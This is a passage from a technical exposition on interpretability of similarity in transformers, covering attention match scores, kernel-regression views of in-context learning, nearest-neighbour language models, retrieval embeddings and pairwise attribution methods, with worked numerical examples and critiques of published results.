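The difference appears after more than one step. Suppose two cases have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the test input is (1, 1) and the step size is 0.5. Both labels have a weight of 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two. If we add a third case whose input is also (1, 0), the first two labels still have a weight of 0.5 each after one step. After two steps, however, the first label has a weight of 0.5 and the second has 0.75, because the first case now shares its influence with its duplicate.

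In a single softmax head with fixed scores, adding a third case can reduce the weights on the first two but can't change their ratio. An experimenter could therefore add a near-copy of one demonstration and check whether that demonstration loses influence relative to the others. The fixed attention budgets that Gao and Gao measured suggest it might. Such a loss wouldn't establish that the model is doing gradient descent, since the scores could change with the prompt, but it would rule out a simple vote with fixed similarities.

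## Measuring which similarity attention uses

In the reader heads that Gao and Gao found, a test input matches a case of the same class only after the heads' learned matrices have transformed both. An experimenter can therefore start with those matrices to find out what a head counts as similar.

### The match score as a formula

Let $h$ be the vector at the position where the answer is due, and $r$ the vector at a case's position. The head multiplies $h$ by the matrix $W_Q$ to get the query and $r$ by $W_K$ to get the key. The dot product of the two is the match score:

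$$q\cdot k=(W_Qh)^\top(W_Kr)=h^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,r=h^\top M r$$

Here $M=W_Q^\top W_K$. The expression is called a bilinear form because it is linear in each vector separately, so doubling either vector doubles the score. Softmax then gives the case a weight proportional to $\exp(h^\top M r/\sqrt{d})$, and this is the head's similarity relation. *SVD-Attention* (2026) points out that the scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product. Tripling $W_Q$ and dividing $W_K$ by three leaves every score unchanged, so we can learn little from either matrix alone.

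If $M$ is diagonal, each feature can match only itself, with its own weight. Craig and Tibshirani used a diagonal matrix for the simpler of their two similarity measures, and note that the matrix of an attention head is typically dense and not symmetric. A small example shows what the extra freedom allows. Suppose the first entry of each vector stands for "heavy" and the second for "large", and the head has learned

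$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A heavy test input, (1, 0), scores 3 with a large case, (0, 1), but 0 with an identical heavy case. Without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, softmax over these two cases gives the large one 95% of the weight. The score isn't symmetric either, because a large test input scores only 1 with a heavy case.

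No distance behaves like this, since nothing can be closer to an item than an exact copy of it. But induction heads depend on this behaviour when they match the current token to a position that stores the same token as "what came just before". Much of kernel theory assumes symmetry, so its theorems may not apply to such a head. Some models for tabular data avoid the problem by using a shared embedding for queries and keys.

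### Which features match which

A singular-value decomposition rewrites $M$ as a sum of simple parts, which splits the score in the same way:

$$h^\top M r=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot h)(v_k\cdot r)$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ in the test input's vector with a direction $v_k$ in the case's vector, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pairing. In the example, the first term pairs "heavy" in the test input with "large" in the case, at strength 3. The second pairs "large" in the test input with "heavy" in the case, at strength 1. The number of terms can't exceed the length of the head's keys. With a residual stream of 4,096 entries and keys of 128 entries, $M$ has almost 17 million entries but at most 128 terms.

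It is easy to read too much into this list. The decomposition makes the directions on each side perpendicular, but a model's features need not be. When two terms have equal strength, the choice of their directions is partly arbitrary. A term raises the score when its two products are both positive or both negative, so both ends of each pair of directions matter. A term that adds the same amount to every case's score has no effect on the weights, however strong it is.

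*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines when the directions correspond to features. In one trained model, four pairs of features mattered to the head. Early in training, an input containing just one of these pairs spread its effect over several terms, but later it produced only one large term. Someone studying a language model has no list of features to check the directions against. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately into simple parts and treats the score as a sum of interactions between them. One part of the query matrix can then interact with several parts of the key matrix, which a singular-value decomposition doesn't allow.

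### Normalisation and position

Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before computing queries and keys, so $h$ and $r$ in the formula are the rescaled vectors. This makes a feature's effect depend on everything else in the vector. Suppose the model rescales vectors to length 1, and the heavy test input also has an unrelated feature of size $\sqrt{3}$. The input's vector has length 2 before rescaling, so rescaling halves its heaviness. Its score with the large case then falls from 3 to 1.5, and that case's weight falls from 95% to 82%. Some models, including Qwen3, also normalise the queries and keys themselves, so in those models $M$ alone doesn't determine the score.

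Position matters too. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so part of the score may come from where the case stands in the prompt. Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding, which turns pairs of entries in the query and key through angles that grow with position. The score then depends on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions:

$$h^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K\,r$$

$R_\Delta$ is the rotation for that distance. In the example, the heavy test input has the query (3, 0) and the large case has the key (1, 0). If their distance corresponds to a rotation of 60 degrees, the score falls from 3 to 1.5, and at 180 degrees it is −3. Real heads have many pairs of entries that rotate at different speeds, and the slowest hardly change over a short prompt. But decomposing $M$ without the rotation describes only a token attending to itself, so the experimenter should include the rotation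 for the distances where the cases are.

### Recovering features from controlled pairs

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) collect the queries and keys that a model computes on chosen prompts. They pair each query with one key that matches it on a feature and one that doesn't, keeping other features the same. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, average each product separately over many matching and non-matching pairs, and subtract the non-matching average from the matching one.

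Suppose the first entry of the query is 2 for fruit and −2 for animals, and the first entry of the key is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals. Their product averages 2 for matching pairs and −2 for non-matching pairs, a difference of 4. For entries that encode only what the two keys share, the average product is the same in both groups, so their difference is zero. A singular-value decomposition of the matrix of differences gives the query directions and the key directions that encode the feature.

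Lee and colleagues first tried this on small attention heads trained to match two known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the features shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them.

They then studied attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, the heads matched items to the category using a single direction in the queries and another in the keys. Swapping two items' key components along that direction moved far more attention from one item to the other than swapping random components did. But some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also have used other features.

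In another task, the prompt listed which of nine objects was in which box and then asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Some heads matched the box by the object's identity and its place in the list. Identity took up nine or ten dimensions and order only two or three. A head could therefore attend to the right box partly because the jam was the second object mentioned. Exchanging both components moved most of the attention, while exchanging either one alone moved less.

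Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could divide it into a part due to identity, a part due to order and an unexplained remainder. The remainder shows how much of the similarity relation these two features miss. If the features overlap, their shares depend on which one the experimenter removes first. The experimenter must also guess the features in advance. These interventions measure changes in attention, not in the model's answer.

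### In-context learning as kernel regression

Some researchers have tried to derive the whole vote from theory instead of measuring one head at a time. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved several results about what a model could do. They showed that a perfectly trained model would weigh possible tasks by how well they fit the demonstrations, and that a variant of attention can do this. This variant coincides with softmax attention as the prompt grows without limit.

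Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, combine a proof of this kind with measurements. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates all text, meaning that a process moves between unobserved states and each state emits a token. Each task begins from its own state, tasks are different enough to tell apart, and the separator between demonstrations signals a fresh start. Under these assumptions, the ideal prediction approaches a similarity-weighted vote with the kernel

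$$K(x,x')=\text{vec}(T_x)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\text{vec}(T_{x'})$$

The matrix $T_x$ describes how the text $x$ moves the process between states, "vec" lists its entries as one vector, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of those entries in the training text. Part of the error shrinks as demonstrations are added, but another part remains and depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text.

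The theorem is about an ideal predictor, and real text doesn't come from a hidden Markov model with known states. The kernel is also a plain dot product, whereas an attention head exponentiates its scores. Han and colleagues call the correspondence with attention a loose analogy and look for signs of it in GPT-J.

Han and colleagues tested each of GPT-J's 448 attention heads (28 layers of 16). For each head, they took the highest attention weight within each demonstration as that demonstration's voting weight, added up the weights for each label, and compared the winning label with GPT-J's own answer. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, they report that the best head agreed with GPT-J 89.2% of the time, although their results table gives 86.4%. Across six datasets, agreement ranged from 62.8% to 86.4% when they chose the best head for each dataset, and from 62.2% to 81.7% when they used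 the same head for all six.

Luck in choosing the best of 448 heads can't explain the result on film reviews. If all the heads guessed at random, the best would agree on about 55% of the 872 reviews in the SST-2 validation set. A more serious worry is that the best head merely counted labels, but there is some evidence against this. Han and colleagues also weighted the votes by similarity scores from two separate sentence encoders, and these votes were right on only 50% and 52% of the reviews, compared with 79% for the best attention head's vote. Encoder scores often differ little between texts, so weighting by them is probably close to counting labels.

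The results on other datasets are weaker. On tweets about hate, irony and offensive language, GPT-J was right only 52% to 54% of the time. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the numbers look inconsistent. The single best head's vote was right on 80.8% of test inputs and GPT-J was right on 38.3%, so the two could agree on at most 57.5% of them, but the reported agreement is 62.2%. Either the figures refer to different heads or test inputs, or one of them is wrong.

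Agreement also doesn't show that a head's attention causes the model's answer. If earlier layers have already classified a review as positive, a head in layer 17 may attend to positive labels as a result. Its attention weights would then predict the answer even if its output had no effect. Han and colleagues didn't remove any heads to test this.

### Do heads attend to cases with similar predictions?

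The theory does suggest a similarity relation to look for. Because $T_x$ determines what is likely to follow $x$, Han and colleagues expected heads to attend to cases that lead to predictions like those for the test input. They ran GPT-J on each text alone and defined

$$\text{sim}(x_1,x_2)=\sum_o P(o\mid x_1)\,P(o\mid x_2)$$

where $P(o\mid x)$ is the probability that the next token is $o$. Suppose GPT-J gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the test input. A case with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a similarity of 0.49, and one with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 has a similarity of 0.18. The measure also rewards confident predictions. A text with equal probabilities for all three tokens has a similarity of only 0.33 to an exact copy of itself.

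They correlated this similarity with attention for every head. They show the results only as a heat map and say the correlations are not high, which they attribute to information lost in going from $T_x$ to the next-token probabilities. The heads with higher correlations tended to be the ones whose votes matched GPT-J's answers. This gives the idea some support, but without the numbers it is hard to say how much of the attention the similarity explains. A simpler feature, such as the sentiment of the review, might explain more.

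Han and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't explain two phenomena. The order of the demonstrations affects language models' answers but wouldn't affect a kernel vote. Models also sometimes perform well with random labels, which would make a vote useless. The journal version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), makes the same practical claims, including that demonstrations resembling the test input should help.

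### Curved data and the Gaussian kernel

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, consider inputs that lie on a curved surface, such as a sphere, inside a larger space. They prove that a five-layer transformer can exactly compute a Nadaraya-Watson vote with a Gaussian kernel. Their construction needs as many heads per layer as the number of cases times the number of input dimensions, and uses softmax only in the last layer.

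They also trained small transformers to predict the values of smooth functions on a sphere, then correlated the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel. The table compares the average correlation over 5,000 test prompts with the correlation a single prompt would need for significance at the 5% level.

| Cases in the prompt | Average correlation | Average p-value | Correlation needed |
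|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The highest correlation comes from only four points, which often line up by chance, so it is the least informative. The relation is clear with 32 cases, but the correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation in scores.

The experiment also doesn't show that attention uses the Gaussian kernel in particular. For points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, a plain dot product has a correlation of 0.90 with the kernel that Shen and colleagues used. An exponentiated dot product can match that kernel perfectly, because all the vectors have the same length. The experiment shows that these small models gave more attention to nearby cases, as they would under many similarity relations.

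Shen and colleagues also ran five sentences through GPT-2, sorted one head's attention scores from highest to lowest, and observed that the curve looked like a kernel. Any set of numbers sorted this way gives a falling curve, so the shape is weak evidence of what the head counts as similar.

### Associative memories and whole prompts

An associative memory stores patterns and, given a cue, retrieves the ones that fit it best. *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses a classic associative memory, the Hopfield network, to argue that each demonstration changes what the model retrieves. In tests on a simplified language model, in-context learning was stronger when demonstrations were accurate, familiar and similar to the test case. Kernel regression makes much the same predictions, so these results don't favour either account. They also don't measure what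 any full-sized model counts as similar.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, apply kernel regression to whole prompts. Their learner compares each new prompt with the training prompts, which are its remembered cases. Each prompt consists of several input-label pairs and a final input, and a linear rule from a limited pool produces its labels, with some noise. The kernel is fixed in advance, so the learner can't develop attention heads or any other new features.

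It nevertheless learned to apply rules from outside the pool. After a few training prompts, it used the average of the rules it had been trained on. After more, and leaving that average aside, its prediction came close to

$$\hat y(x^*)\approx\frac{d}{L+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x^*)$$

Here $L$ is the number of demonstrations and $d$ the number of input dimensions. Apart from the factor in front, this is the vote that one step of gradient descent produces. Theory predicts that, with enough further training, the learner will return to the rules in its pool and weight each one by how well it fits the demonstrations.

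A learner can thus compute a vote among demonstrations without a component for comparing them. So even if a model's answers fit such a vote, the model may not contain an attention head that does the matching.

Turnbull and Simon prove their results for kernels, with some approximations, and then test one consequence on 12-layer transformers. In their theory, learners memorise a pool of rules by picking up its finer statistical irregularities. When they constructed a pool of 256 rules without the most important irregularities, the transformers kept generalising to new rules throughout training. This test measures when trained transformers memorise, but not what their attention heads count as similar. All the experiments use linear regression with normally distributed inputs, which is very different from language.

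### Attention weight and effect on the answer

Even a perfect account of a head's attention would leave open whether a case moved the answer. The head multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, and its output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into a change in the residual stream. If $w$ is the direction that favours one label over another, the direct contribution of case $i$ is

$$c_i=a_i\,(w^\top W_O v_i)$$

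where $a_i$ is the attention weight and $v_i$ the value vector. Suppose a head attends to three cases as follows, with effects in nats:

| Case | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Third | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.40 |

The total of 0.31 is positive only because of the third case, which has the least attention. If the experimenter blocks attention to the third case and softmax redistributes its weight to the other two, the total becomes −0.10 and the head favours the other label. Blocking the first case instead, which has six times as much attention as the third, raises the total to 0.625.

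Attention sinks are an extreme example. Han and colleagues found that GPT-J's heads put much of their attention on the first few tokens of the prompt. Gao and Gao's readers do the same when they have nothing to copy. A large weight on these tokens may only mean that the head is inactive.

Later layers can also change or cancel what a head contributes. Some of the heads that Gao and Gao studied lower the probability of the last label in the prompt, so the same case can raise an answer's probability through one head and lower it through another. By the middle layers, the vector at a label token may also contain information from earlier demonstrations, so attention to that token may draw on several cases.

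The experimenter can also measure how the answer changes when the final position can't attend to a case. They block this attention in one head, then in all heads, and record the change in the margin between the labels each time. As a control, they block attention to another case with a similar attention weight. Information from the blocked case can still reach the answer through positions in between, so it is also worth deleting the case from the prompt and comparing the results.

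### A procedure for measuring a head's similarity relation

1. Choose heads by their effect. Keep those whose removal lowers the margin more than removing random heads from the same layers, and set aside the prompts used for this choice.
2. Collect match scores over controlled pairs. Record the scores just before softmax, so that they include normalisation and position. For each test input, place four kinds of case in turn at the same position in the prompt: same class and same topic, same class only, same topic only, and neither. Keep the label and length the same.
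3. Regress the scores on the candidate features. If the four averages are 3.1, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.8, sharing a class adds 2.1 to the score and sharing a topic adds 0.2. After exponentiation, a shared class multiplies a case's weight by 8.2 and a shared topic by 1.2. To catch heads that match unlike features, include a term for every combination of a test input's class and a case's class, which makes 36 terms for six classes.
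4. Test the result on new pairs, with topics, wordings and positions that played no part in the regression. If the features explain 80% of the variation in the original scores but only 30% in the new ones, the regression has mostly fitted peculiarities of the first set. If the predictions hold up, exchange the class component between the keys of two cases with different labels, predict the change in the margin from the new weights and the value vectors, and compare it with the change in the model's answer.

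## Explaining matches in models that search an external memory

When a model searches an external memory, an experimenter can list the entries the search returned. It is harder to find out why those entries matched the test input and whether they affected the answer.

### A vote over stored contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) added such a memory to an ordinary language model in *Generalization through Memorization*, and called the combination a k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. They ran a trained transformer once over a collection of text and stored one entry for every token. Each entry's key is a vector that the transformer computes from the preceding text, and its value is the token itself. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the memory holds 103 million entries.

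To predict the next token, the program computes the same kind of vector, $f(x)$, for the test input $x$. It finds the 1,024 entries with the nearest keys, a set called $\mathcal N$, and lets each entry vote for its own token:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal N,\;v_i=y}e^{-\|k_i-f(x)\|^2}}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}e^{-\|k_i-f(x)\|^2}}$$

Here $k_i$ is an entry's key and $v_i$ its token. This is the Nadaraya-Watson vote with a Gaussian kernel, restricted to the nearest cases. The program then mixes the vote with the transformer's own prediction, $p_{\text{LM}}$:

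$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

The best mixing weight $\lambda$ on WikiText-103 was 0.25. If the vote gives "parcel" a probability of 0.8 and the transformer gives it 0.2, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that the vote raises a token's probability exactly when $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{LM}}$, whatever the mixing weight. The increase may not change the answer. If "letter" gets 0.1 from the vote and 0.6 from the transformer, the mixture gives it 0.475, which is still higher than the 0.35 for "parcel".

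The formula also gives the exact effect of deleting an entry from the memory. Suppose the search returns only three entries. Two vote for "parcel", with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, and one votes for "letter", with a weight of 0.2. Deleting the entry with weight 0.6 and leaving its place empty lowers the vote for "parcel" to 0.5 and the mixture to 0.275. But a real search would fill the place with the next nearest entry. If that entry votes for "letter" with half the weight of either remaining entry, the vote for "parcel" falls to 0.4 and the mixture to 0.25.

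Khandelwal and colleagues measured prediction with perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 16 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Adding the memory lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the memory held only text that the transformer had already trained on. In another experiment, a transformer trained on 100 million tokens, with a memory built from three billion, reached a perplexity of 13.73, compared with 15.17 for a transformer trained on all three billion without a memory.

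They also changed what counted as similar while keeping the cases and the voting rule the same. On the validation text, perplexity was 17.96 without a memory and 17.07 when the keys were the transformer's final output vectors. It fell to 16.06 when the keys were taken slightly earlier, at the input to the last layer's feed-forward network (the part that processes each position separately). Exact wording explains little of the benefit, since replacing the memory with a model that predicts from the last few words alone improved perplexity by only about 0.2.

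### How much of the gain comes from the cases

Xu, Alon and Neubig looked for the source of this improvement in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023). In their version of the kNN-LM, the memory lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. They noticed that the search used different vectors from those the transformer used for its own predictions, so the improvement might come simply from combining two representations of the same text.

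To test this, they removed the memory and trained a second output layer on the vectors that the search had used. This layer had one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary and stored no cases. Mixing its predictions with the transformer's lowered perplexity to 20.35, so about 55% of the original gain was available without consulting remembered cases.

The rest seems to depend on the cases. Adding more learned vectors per token never closed the gap. When Xu and colleagues stored only a random part of the text, perplexity fell almost linearly as they added entries, and was still falling at 90% of the full memory. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because mixing in a second language model that they had deliberately overfitted to the training text didn't help.

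They also found that a fast, approximate search gave better predictions than an exact one (19.17 against 19.74). Part of this difference depends on the softmax temperature. After they tuned it, exact distances worked better than approximate ones on the full memory, but the approximate list of neighbours still worked better than the exact list. They suspect that the imprecision prevents overfitting. Anyone explaining such a model should record the entries that its own search returned, because a list of the true nearest neighbours may include cases that the model never retrieved.

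Khandelwal and colleagues report that the memory helps most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly repeat the training text. They based this on reading examples in which the vote had done much better than the transformer. These examples can't show how often the vote fails on rare patterns. A fairer check would compare $p_{\text{kNN}}$ with $p_{\text{LM}}$ for all rare tokens and then for all common ones.

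The voting formula suggests that a kNN-LM will do poorly on problems that require reasoning, because an entry can vote only for the token that followed it in the stored text. For the prompt "The first parcel weighs 60 grams and the second weighs 50 grams more, so the second weighs", the nearest stored contexts may have similar wording but different numbers. If the transformer gives "110" a probability of 0.9 and no retrieved entry votes for it, the mixture lowers this to 0.675. The vote also can't combine two entries that each hold half of an answer.

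### Passages in the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, the external memory is a collection of documents. A program splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each one. It also embeds each incoming question, ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's, and copies the top few into a language model's prompt. The model then writes the answer. This is now a common way to let a language model draw on documents that it never saw in training.

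Retrieved passages in the prompt can affect the answer only through the language model's attention heads, as demonstrations do. An explanation therefore has to cover why the search chose a passage and, separately, how the passage affected the answer. In a kNN-LM, the effect on the answer follows from the formula, but here measuring it takes further experiments.

### Why a similarity score belongs to pairs

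The search usually scores a match with the dot product of two embeddings, or with their cosine, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. Either score depends on the two inputs together, so an explanation has to credit pairs of features, one from each input. Methods that explain a classifier often give each feature its own share of the output, which doesn't work here. Suppose the score is 1 if two texts both mention stamps and 0 otherwise. Deleting "stamps" from either text removes the whole score, so each mention would get a share of 1, and the shares would add up to 2 though the score is only 1.

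In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) also point out that linear approximations can't represent an interaction between two texts, because they give each feature a fixed effect regardless of what the other text contains.

Deleting parts of both inputs at once can also mislead. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) imagine a model that treats two garments as similar if both have a special button or both lack it. Hiding the button in one photograph lowers the similarity score, but hiding it in both leaves the score high. An experimenter who averaged the two results might conclude that the button hardly matters.

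### Dividing a score among pairs of tokens

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, worked out how to divide a score among pairs of features. A Siamese encoder is a network that embeds two inputs with the same weights so that a program can compare them. Their method starts from a reference input $r$ whose embedding is zero, which therefore scores zero with everything. It then follows a straight line from the reference to the real input $a$ and adds up how the embedding changes on the way:

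$$e(a)=J_a\,(a-r),\qquad J_a=\int_0^1\frac{\partial e}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x=r+\alpha(a-r)}d\alpha$$

The derivative inside the integral is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each entry of the embedding changes with each entry of the input. $J_a$ is its average along the line, which Möller and colleagues call an integrated Jacobian. Doing the same for the second input $b$ and taking the dot product gives

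$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\sum_{i,j}(a-r_a)_i\,\big(J_a^\top J_b\big)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the references for the two texts. Each term of the sum belongs to one entry of $a$ and one entry of $b$. Adding the terms for each pair of tokens gives a small table whose entries sum to the score.

In effect, the method divides each text's embedding among its tokens. Take the texts "cheap stamps" and "costly stamps", with embeddings of only two entries. Suppose "cheap" contributes (0.6, 0.2) to its text's embedding, "costly" contributes (−0.5, 0.2), and "stamps" contributes (0, 0.7) in both texts. The dot products of these contributions are:

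| | costly | stamps |
|---|---|---|
| **cheap** | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| **stamps** | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The four entries add up to 0.51, which is the dot product of the two texts' embeddings, (0.6, 0.9) and (−0.5, 0.9). The texts match because both are about stamps, although the disagreement over price lowers the score. Adding up each row would give "cheap" a total of −0.12, which doesn't show that it conflicts with one word and weakly matches the other.

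### The reference input and the approximation error

Ordinary encoders have no obvious input with an embedding of zero, so Möller and colleagues use a sequence of padding tokens (fillers with no meaning) as the reference and subtract its embedding from that of every text. The reference determines what counts as no similarity, so changing it can turn a match into a mismatch. For example, two texts with embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a dot product of 8. If the reference has the embedding (3, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose dot product is −1.

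Because of this shift, Möller and colleagues had to train their encoders further. They also replaced the cosine with a plain dot product, since dividing by the length of a zero vector is impossible. These changes reduced accuracy slightly. Measured by cosine, the best adjusted encoder had a rank correlation of 0.859 with the benchmark's similarity ratings, against 0.876 without the adjustment. The exact method therefore explains the adjusted encoder, not the one a search system may already use. A later version gives approximate attributions for unmodified encoders.

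The integral is also approximated, by averaging the Jacobian at $N$ points along the line. For example, suppose the encoder squares a single number, the reference is 0 and both inputs are 1, so the true score is 1. Using only the derivative at the input gives a score of 4. Averaging over ten equally spaced points, the last of them at the input itself, gives 1.21, and using 50 points gives 1.04.

An experimenter can measure the error by comparing the sum of the table with the actual score. When Möller and colleagues attributed the score of an encoder based on the language model MPNet to the vectors at layer 9, 50 points gave an average error of 0.005. At layer 7 they needed 1,000 points to reach 0.002, and in earlier layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500. Deeper layers take less computation to analyse, but their vectors also carry information about neighbouring words, so a large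 value for "stamps" at layer 9 might partly reflect "cheap".

Heat maps of the strongest pairs can also be unreliable. In 1,000 test pairs, the top 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative entries often cancel. Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of all entries to bring the standard deviation below 5%.

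### Other ways to fill in the table

Möller and colleagues describe their attributions as faithful because they provably add up to the score. This is a useful check, but many different attributions can have the same total. For a score of 0.51, a table with 0.51 in one cell and zeros elsewhere would also pass. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, accept that no such method is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggest treating the results of different methods as separate pieces of evidence.

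One alternative is BiLRP, which extends layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of inputs. It passes the value of one embedding entry backwards through the network, using a rule at each layer to divide the value among that layer's inputs. It repeats this for every entry of both embeddings, then multiplies the two resulting tables. Opitz and colleagues explain that this product has the same form as the product of integrated Jacobians, but its numbers come from the layer rules instead of an average along a line.

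The two methods agree for a linear network with no constant terms if BiLRP uses the simplest rule and the reference is zero. In other networks they can disagree, and comparing them shows which entries depend on the choice of method. Both methods need a lot of computation. With 1,024-dimensional embeddings, building the two tables takes 2,048 backward passes through the network, and integrated Jacobians need that many at every point along the line.

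If the experimenter can't see inside the encoder, it is still possible to fit an explanation from outside. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues make many small changes to two texts, record the distance that the model assigns each time, and fit

$$\delta(x,y)\approx(\bar x-\bar y)^\top A\,(\bar x-\bar y)$$

The vectors $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ record which words each text contains, and $A$ is a matrix with a value for every pair of words. In one example, a model gave a distance of 0.38 between "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard". "Harp" and "keyboard" each add to the distance because each is missing from the other sentence, and the pair reduces it, presumably because both are instruments. With made-up values for these three contributions, the sum might be 0.30 + 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.38.

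Words that the two sentences share contribute nothing, because they cancel in $\bar x-\bar y$. The method is therefore better at explaining the distance between two texts than at explaining why a search matched them. The contributions add up to the fitted distance, so the experimenter still has to check how well the fit predicts the model's own distances.

### Features of retrieval embeddings

A table of token pairs gets hard to read when one text has ten tokens and the other has 300. Several groups instead use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large list:

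$$e\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength in this text, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most strengths are zero. Researchers typically find out what a feature stands for by giving a language model the texts in which the feature is strongest and asking for a short description.

Explaining a match with features still requires considering pairs of features. Suppose a question has feature 1 at strength 0.8 and feature 2 at 0.3, while a passage has feature 1 at 0.5 and feature 3 at 0.6. Let all directions have length 1 and $b$ be zero. The shared feature contributes 0.40 to the dot product. If the directions of features 2 and 3 have a dot product of 0.5, that pair adds another 0.09, which a list of only the shared features would omit.

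Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 8.8 million web passages from a search model called SimLM. They then ran searches with the reconstructed embeddings to see how much had been lost. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none was in the top ten, and averaged the scores. SimLM's original embeddings scored 0.411. The reconstructed embeddings scored 0.328 with about 32 active features per text and 0.371 with 128.

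Using more active features gave a more accurate picture of the search but made each feature harder to interpret. Park and colleagues gave a language model nine passages in which a feature was strong and one in which it was absent. The language model found the odd one out 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% of the time with 128.

They also asked people to predict which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a question, given descriptions of the features in each text. People were right more than 90% of the time, but they could also read the passages, so some of this accuracy may come from their own judgement of relevance. Running the same test without the descriptions would show how much the descriptions helped.

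Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, avoid cross terms by ranking medical passages directly by the cosine of their feature strengths. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", they list the four features that best separate a relevant passage, which their system ranked first, from an irrelevant one, which it ranked sixth. Multiplying each feature's strength in the question by its strength in the passage gives its contribution to the score:

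| Feature | Strength in question | Contribution, passage ranked 1st | Contribution, passage ranked 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Total | | 0.594 | 0.424 |

These features supply about three quarters of each passage's score. The largest part of the relevant passage's lead comes from "quality of life", the subject of the question. The label "pandemic impact" looks wrong, since the question doesn't mention a pandemic. The feature probably responds to impact in general.

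Five medical experts tested such labels by judging from a feature's description whether the feature would be active in a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the features came from the 60 that had scored best in an automatic version of the test, in which a language model made the predictions. Over a wider set of features, the correlation between the model's predictions and the features' actual activity averaged only 0.44 on passages from the training collection.

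This account is exact for Bouchacourt and Brison's system, but that system differs from the original search model. They trained its features both to rewrite the embeddings and to bring questions closer to relevant passages. With 64 active features per text, this raised a standard ranking score from 53.1 to 57.1 on the collection they trained on, but lowered it from 38.2 to 31.9 on a collection about nutrition. So the features don't reliably explain why the original embeddings ranked a passage as they did.

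Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested their features on the original embeddings. For each question and document, they chose features active in both and measured how the original similarity score changed when they removed those features' directions from the document's embedding, and when they kept only those directions. Removing the directions lowered the score on all seven datasets, and keeping only them raised it. Features active in the document but not in the question had the opposite effect.

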